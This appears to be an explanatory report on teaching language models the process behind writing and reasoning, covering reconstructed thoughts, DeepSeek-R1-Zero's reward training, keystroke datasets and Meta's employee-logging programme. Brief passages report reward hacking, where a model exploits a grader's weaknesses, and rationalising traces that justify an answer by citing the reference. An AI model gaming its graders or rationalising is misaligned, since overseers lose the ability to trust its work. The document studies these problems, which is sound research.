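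Tan and colleagues compared average accuracy on five reasoning tests after a final round of reward training on mathematics. Llama scored 0.12 without any mid-training, 0.16 after mid-training on raw text, 0.35 after training to imitate thoughts, and 0.38 after training that also rewarded useful ones, so most of the gain came from imitation.

The results differed for Qwen3-8B, which was much better at reasoning to begin with. Imitating the inserted thoughts lowered its scores on all five tests, including a fall from 91% to 64% on GSM8K. Rewarding useful thoughts brought most scores back to about where they had started, with a modest gain on difficult science questions. Mid-training on raw text also hurt Qwen, so the thoughts were not the only cause. Still, reconstructed thoughts may be of little use to a model whose own reasoning is already better.

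In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed revision, a part of the process that explanations of finished text tend to leave out. They had found that reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20.9% to 67.3% on a mathematics contest, but only from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks. When they had another model classify the reasoning, the reasoning for writing tasks was mostly planning, with very little checking or backtracking.

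Liu and colleagues therefore made drafts for a model to learn from. One model wrote an answer, and a judge model scored it and listed its faults. The first model then restated the criticism as if it had spotted the faults itself, and revised the draft. They kept only revisions that raised the score, which gave them 3,000 examples for fine-tuning.

A comparison in the paper isolates the effect of training on the writing process fairly well. Qwen3-8B scored 76.7 on WritingBench after training on only the final versions, and 80.7 after training on the same versions with the reflections and revisions that led to them. Ordinary distillation from a larger Qwen model gave 78.8. A later stage of reward training raised the score to 82.2, or to 83.8 when the rewards also depended on whether each reflection found a real fault and led to a suitable change in the final text. However, language models graded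 the writing both in training and on the test, so part of the improvement may come from learning to write text that such models score highly.

Unlike the thoughts in the other experiments, these traces describe real revisions, since a model wrote the weaker draft and then the better one. But the doubts are staged. They came from the judge, and the prompts encouraged the writer to express them with phrases like "Wait, I found that...".

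### People reconstructing other people's thoughts

People can also reconstruct the missing thoughts. In *COIG-Writer*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 university students and trained them for eight hours to work backwards from a piece of writing. The resulting dataset covers 1,665 Chinese texts in 51 genres, including advertisements, essays, poems and martial-arts fiction.

For each text, a student first wrote a request that might have prompted it, specific enough to lead towards the text but loose enough to leave the writer some choices. The student then described a path from the request to the text, covering how the writer might have understood the task, why they chose the structure and style, which cultural references suited the audience, and how the story or argument developed. The instructions also asked for thoughts about revision, although the students had only the published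 version. Students and reviewers then checked that the request, thoughts and text fitted together. Eight graduate-level specialists in Chinese literature led the last review, in which about 70% of the material passed at the first attempt. The thoughts average 1,089 characters, about half the length of the texts.

To test whether the material helped, the researchers fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on it, with varying amounts of general training data. Four evaluators compared each version's writing with that of a model trained on 20,000 general examples and nothing from *COIG-Writer*. They didn't know which model had produced which text.

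| Training data | Share of Chinese comparisons won |
|---|---|
| *COIG-Writer* alone | 35.8% |
| *COIG-Writer* and 2,000 general examples | 42.2% |
| *COIG-Writer* and 10,000 general examples | 50.0% |
| *COIG-Writer* and 20,000 general examples | 62.8% |

*COIG-Writer* credits the final result to the thoughts, which it says taught the model narrative logic while the general data kept its language natural. The experiment can't establish that, because the winning model was trained on both the students' thoughts and 1,665 carefully chosen pieces of creative writing that weren't in the other model's training data. Nobody trained a model on the same requests and texts with the thoughts removed, which is the comparison Liu and colleagues made for their drafts. The benefit also didn't carry over to English, where the best mixture won only 46.5% of comparisons.

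### How much comes from the stronger model?

When a stronger model writes the thoughts, a student model's improvement could be due to distillation alone, in which case it would be weak evidence that finished text contains recoverable thoughts.

The paraphrases in Ruan and colleagues' experiment give some idea of how large this effect is. GPT-4o-mini wrote those too, and included reasoning in them. On MATH, reconstructed thoughts beat fresh web pages by about 14 percentage points, and the paraphrases alone account for eight of those points. So more than half of the gain could come from training on GPT-4o-mini's reasoning in any form.

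Another version of the experiment separated the thoughts from their passages and mixed them with unrelated text. The model scored 22.4% on MATH, three points less than with the thoughts in place. But its score on GSM8K fell from 33.6% to 20.2%, slightly below the result for paraphrases. The connection between a thought and its passage therefore seems to matter, but much more for GSM8K than for MATH.

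Bootstrapping answers the objection better, but only partially. In the later rounds, GPT-4o-mini contributed nothing new, the text stayed the same, and each model started from the same copy of TinyLlama. The improvement from one round to the next must therefore have come from better thoughts that the model had produced itself. However, every run began with about 550 million tokens of thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. The experiments do not show whether the loop would start without them, or whether it would work for a much larger model on text outside mathematics.

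In one comparison in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, thoughts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters taught a student more than thoughts from a similar model with 7 billion, raising its score on a mathematics contest from 11.7% to 17.7%. This suggests that students don't simply absorb the ability of the model that wrote the thoughts, since the larger model should then have been the better teacher. But both models had learned to reason from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and the smaller one may just have written in a way that suited the student. The paper also doesn't compare the thoughts with paraphrases by the same model, so its threefold gain mixes the two effects.

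The distinction matters a lot to a developer whose own model is already the strongest, because it has no better model to learn from and would have to rely on something like bootstrapping. A company that wants a good small model can use whatever stronger model is available, so the distinction hardly matters to it.

### Explanations after the fact

GPT-4o-mini, the models behind Thinking Augmented Pre-training and the students who worked on COIG-Writer all saw the finished text before they wrote the thoughts. Those thoughts may therefore be rationalisations, or reasons found afterwards for conclusions that the text's author reached in another way.

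This is a known problem when models explain answers. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) wanted reasoning traces for problems too hard for their teacher model, so in *HEAL* they gave it the correct answers as hints. They warn that a model given the answer tends to take shortcuts. In a blatant case, it writes that the answer must be 36 because the reference answer is 36.

Zhang and colleagues filter out such traces by looking for steps that are surprising but make the answer obvious. For each step, they divide its perplexity (a measure of how unexpected it was) by the model's remaining uncertainty about the answer. An ordinary step might have a perplexity of 2 and leave an uncertainty of 1, for a ratio of 2, while a leap to the answer might have a perplexity of 12 and leave an uncertainty of 0.1, for a ratio of 120. They rank the traces by their highest ratio, ignoring the concluding steps, and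 discard the top fifth.

But a real insight can look much the same. In the windmill proof, the solver starts by picking a line that splits the points into two equal groups. This choice is surprising and makes the rest of the proof easier. A filter like this could throw out some of the most valuable thoughts along with the fake ones. It also tests only whether the reasoning leads smoothly to the answer, which a good rationalisation does too.

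In mathematics, it may not matter much whether the reconstructed reasoning matches the original. The algebra that leads to 890 is correct whether or not anyone first found the answer that way, and a model that learns it can use it elsewhere. In one experiment, *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* replaced an imagined reader's thoughts with the output of a model specially trained to recover the reasoning behind a given answer. The results were slightly better on some tests and worse on others. If being closer to the original reasoning were important for test scores, the experiment might have shown a clearer gain.

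The difference between a reconstructed thought and the original matters more when the writer had to find something out. In the worked example, the winning thought about the bridge includes the figure of 39,000 vehicles, which the journalist found in the city's counts. But the model could have worked backwards to that number from "31,000" and "a fifth fewer". Even if the thought included "check the traffic counts", the model would not have checked them. A model trained on many such thoughts could easily fall into the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, treating its own invented figures as evidence.

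Reconstruction can also add new mistakes. One page in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* is about the rediscovery of a rare pheasant pigeon in Papua New Guinea. The thoughts that follow it include two false claims that were not on the page, that pheasants are usually flightless and that pigeons are flightless too. The model learns to predict these claims in the same way as the rest of the text.

Dead ends are even harder to recover, because a finished text rarely shows which ones its author tried. Ruan and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini's thoughts as consistent and clean, which makes them useful for teaching but also somewhat like finished text. The motivated proofs that Frieder and colleagues got from models had the same weakness.

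None of these projects compared its reconstructed thoughts with the author's own. A direct comparison would be imperfect, because people can be wrong about their own thinking, but keystroke logs would allow a limited first test. Researchers could show a model the German student's finished remark that the career prospects "are very appealing" and see whether it predicts that the student had first written something much stronger.

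## The case for letting models find their own process

Recording people and reconstructing their thoughts are both based on the assumption that a model should learn how people work. The argument for relying on reward instead starts from the claim that predicting finished text already pushes a model to learn a good deal about how texts are produced.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Training on human text therefore need not limit a model to roughly the ability of the people who wrote it. One example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but the product comes first on the page, so a model must factor 8,633 to predict "89".

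Ordinary writing is often harder to predict than to produce. Scientists learn their results by running an experiment, while a model has to predict the results section from the text before it. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because a writer can make one without trying, but predicting that particular mistake requires knowing the writer well.

A model can therefore keep improving its predictions by learning more about where texts come from, even after it reaches human ability. A model predicting the figure of 31,000 vehicles would benefit from knowing how busy old bridges are, how much traffic a new tunnel takes away, and which numbers journalists look up.

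But an incentive to learn something doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models will not factor large numbers, however often lists of numbers and their factors appear in the training data. Some commenters on his essay objected that the best possible score on a prediction task is a poor guide to the score a limited system will reach. Others replied that Yudkowsky only meant to show that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. I think the argument succeeds on that narrower reading, but it doesn't show how much of the process any actual model learns.

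A model can also have information about a process without being able to carry it out. When models that Ye and colleagues trained on correct solutions made a mistake, their activations often reflected it, but the models could not correct it. Supporters of this position expect training with reward to teach models to act on such information.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making its higher-scoring attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it with outcome supervision to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 Base, without first fine-tuning on worked examples.

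Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure. A prompt told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, but not how to reason. For each question the model wrote a group of 16 responses. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran computer code against tests. It also gave a reward for following the format. Each response then received an "advantage", a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

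Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here is an invented group of four responses to the question "What is the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5?" The right answer is 1.

| Response | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 leaves 2. Powers of 2 leave 2, 4, 3, 1, then repeat. 100 is a multiple of 4." | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| "7 leaves 2, so 7¹⁰⁰ leaves 2." | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
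| "The remainders go 2, 4, 3, 1. 100 is even, so take the second." | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "7 × 100 is 700, which 5 divides." | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right response gets 0.75/0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. (If all four follow the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out.) Training then adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

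¼ × Σᵢ (new probability of response i / old probability of response i) × Aᵢ

Before any update, every ratio is 1 and the total is zero. If an update makes the right response 10% more likely and each wrong response 5% less likely, the total becomes ¼ × (1.1 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.95 × 0.58), or about 0.06. The full method also limits how far one update can move the model and adds a penalty if it moves too far from an earlier version.

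The advantage applies to the whole response, so training doesn't single out noticing the repeating pattern as the useful step. But across thousands of questions, steps that tend to precede right answers become more common. If the fourth response had reached 1 by a lucky guess, it would have received the same advantage as the first. If all four had been wrong, none would have scored above the others, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

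Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human contestant. Its responses also grew steadily longer. The model began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Part of the growth in length depended on the developers doubling the maximum length after 8,200 steps, when both length and accuracy jumped.

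Guo and colleagues left out human examples of reasoning on purpose. They argue that these examples are slow to collect and carry people's biases, and that a model that copies them can't improve much on them or discover better methods that no person would use.

DeepSeek's later experiments only partly support this. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, starting with several thousand examples of conversational, human-like thinking. After that stage, the new model scored 59.0% on the AIME. Reward training raised this to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. But R1-Zero still did better on a Chinese school olympiad, scoring 88.1% against R1's 78.8%. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly less accurate. The most effective way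 for a model to work may not be the easiest for people to follow. Starting with human-like examples doesn't seem to have lowered R1's scores much overall, but the two models differed in too many stages of training to be sure.

R1-Zero also depended on human work, because DeepSeek-V3 Base had already been trained on a huge amount of text, including whatever forum arguments and worked corrections that text contained. Gandhi and colleagues found that a model's habits before reward training matter. Qwen, which already checked its work, gained far more from reward than Llama did. R1-Zero shows that developers don't have to collect human reasoning for the reward stage, but not what would happen if a model had never encountered any.

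### Learning to judge steps from verdicts alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, found that models that judge solutions can learn to tell sound reasoning from lucky guesses without step-by-step labels, even though outcome supervision rewards both equally.

In one experiment, a model read a problem and a solution it had not written, divided into steps. It wrote out its reasoning, labelled each step valid or invalid, and judged whether the final answer was correct. It was rewarded if that final judgement was right, regardless of how it had labelled the steps. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved from 60.3 to 85.2 (out of 100) on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A larger, older model trained on human-written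 step labels scored 56.5.

Fan and colleagues explain this with information theory. Let D be whether the solution's answer is right, Y the true labels of its steps, R what the model has computed from reading the solution before it writes anything, and T the thought it then writes. H measures uncertainty in bits, and I(T; Y | R) is the information that the thought adds about the steps. If the model gets a share Pₑ of its verdicts wrong, then:

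I(T; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

If a model can't tell on first reading whether an answer is right, but later judges it accurately, it must have gained information about the answer by writing out its thoughts. And if the validity of the steps largely determines whether the answer is right, that information is also information about the steps.

Suppose half the solutions are right and reading them gives no clue as to which, so H(D | R) is 1 bit. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, H_b(Pₑ) is about 0.29 bits. If knowing every step's label would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the answer, the thought must contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.61 bits of information about the steps.

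A thought consisting of the single word "wrong" could satisfy this bound, because a wrong answer usually means that some step was bad, but the thought wouldn't identify which one. The evidence that the models locate errors comes from the experiments. Two people with doctoral-level training examined 60 judgements by another of the trained models. The model had located the first error correctly in 47 cases, and had also explained it correctly in 38 of those.

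Each term in the formula suggests a way the method could fail. A model may be able to guess the verdict from superficial features of the solution without checking the steps. Training may fail to make the verdicts accurate. Or the steps may not determine the outcome, as when an AI agent fails at a task because of something it never did. On such tasks, the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

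The last condition is that the model can already check steps in writing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, got better at verdicts, but its step labels improved at first and then got worse. A version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. When Fan and colleagues had another model give labels without writing out any reasoning, it barely improved.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to models like R1-Zero, which solve problems instead of judging solutions. When Fan and colleagues trained a model to solve problems by rewarding right answers, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. The same model scored 77.7 when trained as a judge.

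A developer can write problems that a solver is less likely to get right by luck. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined questions so that each needed the answer to the one before. A model that gets the first part wrong will usually get the final answer wrong too, so rewarding the final answer partly checks the steps. Training on pairs of questions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

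### Does reward teach anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that reward lets a model discover its own methods. They compared reward-trained models with the same models before reward training, called base models, and gave both many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

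An invented case with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| Model | Chance per attempt, problem 1 | Chance per attempt, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reward training has made this model much more reliable, but the model has lost the ability to solve the second problem.

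Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematical questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points after 128 attempts. For 24 of the 25 hardest school word problems that a base model solved, they found at least one response with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses didn't explain the result. They concluded that reward had mostly made the model more likely to use good methods it already had.

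Distillation, by contrast, produced a model that outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. It was fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so written records of another model's work seem to have added methods that training with rewards had not. This is some evidence against the view that models need only rewards. But R1 had itself learned largely through rewards, so the useful records were not simply records of human work.

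Later work supports parts of this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after reward training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the early gain came from putting answers in the expected format, though longer training also modestly improved the model's reasoning.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. If a model gets one of eight training attempts right, its estimated chance of success is 1/8, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can make the model's responses less varied. When Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems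 during training, some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved in all 256 attempts.

They then trained mainly on problems with few or no successes. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% for the base model to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On their other three tests, pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. So reward training doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but these results are weak evidence that it widens that range by much.

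The clearest case of a new ability comes from a task that was unlikely to be in any model's training data. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game about sorting robots into programming puzzles with their own syntax. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help, since there were none to reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family.

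The model saw no demonstrations of how to solve those puzzles, but it did need a reward designed to recognise partial progress. The training carried over to harder and recombined versions of other programming tasks, but much less well to problems that required a very different approach.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then rewarded them for right answers to problems of various lengths. On problems within the original range, reward improved accuracy on the first attempt but not the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). Rewarding answers to problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, let the models solve problems they had previously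 failed to solve in 128 attempts. Reward could also help the models apply a skill from one setting, such as zoos, in an unfamiliar one, such as schools, but only if at least about 1% of pretraining examples came from the unfamiliar setting. This would mean that familiar mathematics tests leave little room for new abilities to appear.

What a model sees before reward training can also determine which methods it ends up with. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught three models to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers. One learned to work forwards from the start, one learned to work backwards from the result, and one was taught a random mixture of the two methods. All three began with about 80% accuracy on short problems. After reward training on longer problems, the forwards model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards model at about 50%, and neither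 invented the other's method. The mixed model exceeded 95% by learning which method suited which problem.

These experiments suggest that training with reward can lead a model to combine and extend methods, but that the model needs some methods to start from. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) advises developers to teach basic skills and let reward combine them, instead of collecting expensive records of complex reasoning. If that holds for large models, it would weaken the case for recording experts at work on hard problems, though models might still need examples of simpler ways of working, such as backtracking.

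### The proofs of late 2026

OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. There was no existing proof for the models to memorise, and no record of a person finding one. Models can evidently solve hard problems without a record of how people solved those same problems.

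But the proof doesn't show that the models learned to do it from reward alone. The leading laboratories have not said what process data they used, so the training could have included mathematicians' notes, reconstructed thoughts or reasoning traces written to order, as well as rewards for right answers. The proof also doesn't settle the dispute with Yue and colleagues. To settle it, someone would have to run the base model many times on the same problem to see whether it ever found a proof.

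### Work that nobody can check automatically

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that writing is much harder to reward than mathematics. An essay has no known right answer to compare it with, so a developer usually has another model score it, and the model in training can learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. In R1's final stage of reward training, DeepSeek used scores based on human preferences in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to this "reward hacking". For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on examples that people had prepared.

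Training R1-Zero without such tasks avoided the problem but limited its abilities in writing and open-ended questions. Liu and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tried to reward useful revisions, with language models as the graders.

A program could check the journalist's figure of 31,000 against the city's traffic counts. It would have much more trouble deciding whether one closed lane justified dropping the claim that the tunnel had caused the fall.

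## What records exist and whether more can be collected

Programs can't easily judge whether a claim is too strong, but a model might learn something from records of journalists making that kind of decision. Researchers have released more process records than one might expect, but the detailed collections are small and the large ones consist mostly of saved versions of the text.

### Keystrokes and eye movements

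Tian and colleagues' collection of logged essays, KLiCKe, is unusually large for an open set of keystroke logs. They hired adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Each writer had 30 minutes to argue a position on a question adapted from an old American college entrance test. A program on the web page logged every key press and mouse action with its time in milliseconds, the cursor's position and the resulting change to the text, so a researcher can replay the whole session.

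At least two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 6. A developer might use the scores to select sessions that produced good essays. How people typed only weakly predicted how well they wrote. In a sample of 400 essays, half by non-native speakers, a statistical model accounted for 59% of the variation in scores. Typing speed and vocabulary, which Tian and colleagues had tested separately, made up about three quarters of that. Five keystroke measures, including the length of pauses and the share of text deleted, made up 13%. These measures are crude, though, and ignore what the writer changed.

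The task's rules kept some of the most interesting behaviour out of the logs. Tian and colleagues told the writers not to use reference materials, and the page warned anyone who was inactive for more than two minutes or moved to another window. The journalist who spent four minutes on the traffic counts would have triggered both warnings.

Tian and colleagues also describe two smaller collections that are closer to ordinary work. For LIFT, 617 Dutch secondary-school students wrote texts based on sources, and the logs show how the students used the sources. Pro-Text contains about 202,000 tokens of French writing, including ten reports by social workers. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, has logs from test centres around the world but generally doesn't make them freely available.

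*A Process-oriented Dataset of Revisions during Writing* (Conijn, Dux Speltz and colleagues, 2020) combines keystrokes with eye tracking, which can help to distinguish a writer who has stopped to reread an earlier paragraph from one who is staring at the cursor. All 65 writers were students. Twenty graduate students summarised an academic article, and the other 45 students wrote short argumentative essays, 25 of them in English as a second language.

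The logs contained 7,120 revisions, about 110 per student. Five annotators labelled each revision using replays of the typing that showed where the student was looking. Their labels and software measurements gave 49 features per revision, such as its size, its position and whether it changed the meaning. One student made many small changes while drafting, then spent the last five minutes going through the text from beginning to end. Another wrote straight through and made no final pass.

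### What saved versions miss

All 7,120 revisions took place within single drafts. A revision history that contained only each student's finished draft would show none of them.

Even a copy saved every few minutes would usually contain only the result of a revision, because revisions took about three seconds on average and about 86% of them were at the point where the student was already typing.

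Software that compares two copies also has to infer what happened between them. It typically looks for a short list of changes that would turn the first copy into the second. If a writer deletes a sentence and writes a new one that shares half its words, the comparison will probably show a light edit. The comparison also can't recover the order of the changes.

It is less clear how much of the missing detail would be worth training on. About half of the revisions corrected typos, and two thirds affected less than a whole word. A language model doesn't hit the wrong key, so it has little to learn from such corrections. But around 14% of the revisions changed the meaning, which is still roughly 15 per student in one short session.

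Those changes were hard to interpret even with a full replay. Annotators' agreement on what kind of change in meaning a revision made was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Conijn and colleagues also had to leave out what triggered each revision, because neither the keystrokes nor the eye movements showed it.

Almost none of the revisions changed a text's overall aim or one of its subtopics. That is unsurprising for short student tasks, but it means that a keystroke log of one sitting is also incomplete. Authors often rethink a whole argument over weeks or months, and a series of saved versions may record those changes better.

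### Revision histories

Wikipedia keeps the successive versions of its articles, and researchers have used them for years. *WikiAtomicEdits* (Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues, 2018) extracted 43 million edits in eight languages, each of which inserted or deleted a single continuous phrase within a sentence. This restriction makes the edits easy to study but excludes most real rewriting. Successive edits to an article also often come from different people, so a deletion may record a disagreement between two editors rather than one writer's change of mind.

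*Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) introduced IteraTeR, a dataset of about 31,000 revisions of whole documents, drawn from Wikipedia, news articles and scientific preprints. People labelled about 4,000 individual edits by their apparent purpose, such as making a sentence clearer or changing its meaning. These labels are useful, but they are outsiders' guesses at what the author wanted.

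Scientific papers have longer histories. For *arXivEdits*, Jiang, Xu and Stevens (2022) matched sentences across successive versions of 751 preprints and labelled the changes in 1,000 sentence pairs. For *CASIMIR*, Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2024) collected 15,646 articles from OpenReview, a website where authors post submissions and reviewers comment on them. They used software to match the sentences and label the purpose of each edit, which allowed the larger scale but makes individual labels less reliable.

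*ARIES*, by D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023), comes closest to recording why an author changed something. It links peer reviewers' comments to the edits authors made in response. If a reviewer asks how a method compares with a simpler one and the next version has a new paragraph on that comparison, the reason for the paragraph is fairly clear. But the doubt came from the reviewer, and the dataset can't show which weaknesses the authors noticed and fixed themselves before submitting.

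All the collections of papers have the same limitation. Even a paper's first version is one that its authors were willing to show to strangers, so it is already finished text in most respects.

### Program histories

Programmers usually attach a short message to each commit. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) compiled CommitPack, a dataset of 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages. It is the only collection here that approaches the size of a pretraining corpus, but much of it is repetition because each entry includes the whole file before and after the change.

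Commit messages are often uninformative. A message such as "fix bug" contains very little information about how the programmer found the bug. When Muennighoff and colleagues kept only commits whose messages read like clear instructions, about 2 gigabytes remained, or 0.05% of the total.

The traces that Ross and Srivastava studied, from the educational website Pencil Code, include many more of the failed attempts. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) used software to transcribe and analyse recordings of 640 people thinking aloud as they played a number game similar to Countdown.

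| Dataset | What it records | From whom | How much | Open? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLiCKe | Keystrokes, mouse actions, essay scores | US adults paid online | 4,992 essays | Yes | Looking things up |
| LIFT | Keystrokes, use of sources | Dutch secondary students | 617 writers | Yes | Adult and professional writing |
| Pro-Text | Keystrokes | French-language students, children, social workers | 202,000 tokens | Yes | The writers' reasons |
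| Conijn and colleagues | Revisions taken from keystrokes and eye movements | University students | 65 sessions, 7,120 revisions | Yes | What triggered a revision |
| ScholaWrite | Keystrokes over months | Academic authors | Five preprints | Yes | Work outside the editor |
| WikiAtomicEdits | Single insertions and deletions | Wikipedia editors | 43 million edits | Yes | Larger rewrites |
| IteraTeR | Successive versions | Wikipedia, news and preprint authors | About 31,000 document revisions | Yes | Changes between versions |
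| arXivEdits | Successive versions | Preprint authors | 751 papers | Yes | Drafts before the first preprint |
| CASIMIR | Successive versions and peer reviews | Authors on OpenReview | 15,646 papers | Yes | Drafts before submission |
| ARIES | Review comments linked to edits | Computer science authors and reviewers | Several thousand comments | Yes | The authors' own doubts |
| CommitPack | Files before and after each commit | Programmers | 4 terabytes | Yes | Most failed attempts |
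| Pencil Code | Successive versions of programs | Students learning to code | 3.8 million traces | Unclear | Typing between versions |
| Game of 24 recordings | Speech during a number game | Adult volunteers | 640 people | Unclear | Thoughts nobody voiced |
| COIG-Writer | Reconstructed thoughts | Chinese university students | 1,665 texts | Yes | The original author's process |

### The size of a keystroke corpus

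KLiCKe is big by the standards of writing research but tiny by those of pretraining. Its writers made 3,364.73 keystrokes each on average:

4,992 × 3,364.73 ≈ 16.8 million keystrokes

The number of tokens depends on how a developer turns the log into text. With one token per keystroke, it is 16.8 million. If the developer also writes out the time, the cursor position and the change to the text, each keystroke might take about 20 tokens:

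16.8 million × 20 ≈ 336 million tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the share is:

336 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.000022, or about 0.002%

Even on this generous count, a developer would need around 45,000 corpora the size of KLiCKe to match Llama's training data. At one token per keystroke, the developer would need nearly 900,000. The generous count also overstates the corpus's value, since most of the extra tokens would be times and positions.

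Cost might be less of an obstacle than these ratios suggest. Tian and colleagues paid each successful writer $12. If a company wanted keystroke logs to make up 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, it would need 150 billion tokens of them. At 20 tokens per keystroke, one session yields about 67,000 tokens, so the company would need 2.2 million sessions and pay the writers about $27 million. At one token per keystroke, it would pay over $500 million. A large AI company could easily afford the first sum, but it would be buying millions of half-hour essays by people who may not write especially well.

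A smaller process dataset can still be useful for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used only 3,000 examples of revision. Size matters more if a skill is difficult to add after pretraining, which Ye and colleagues found to be true of error correction.

An employer can collect far more keystroke data than a research team, without commissioning any essays. Suppose a company logs the keystrokes of 40,000 employees, and each types only as much in a working day as a KLiCKe writer did in one session. It would record about 135 million keystrokes a day, eight times as many as KLiCKe contains, and about 34 billion over 250 working days.

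### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would install software on their work computers to gather training data, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of approved apps and websites. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the list included hundreds of websites, among them Google, GitHub and Slack.

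Meta wanted the data for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It told staff in a memo that models had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and a spokesperson told Fortune that models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. This aim is narrower than capturing how people think, but the logs would also have included a good deal of drafting and deleting, because employees write in many of the tools on the list.

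Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence lab, as saying in 2024 that no pool of valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere", so companies had to work out how to produce it.

Employees asked Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, how they could opt out, and he replied that they couldn't on a company laptop. Some worried that the software would record their health or financial information, since it could run while they used Gmail. Bosworth suggested that they avoid checking personal email at work and said that the project had completed a privacy review. That week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and some employees feared that they were training their own replacements.

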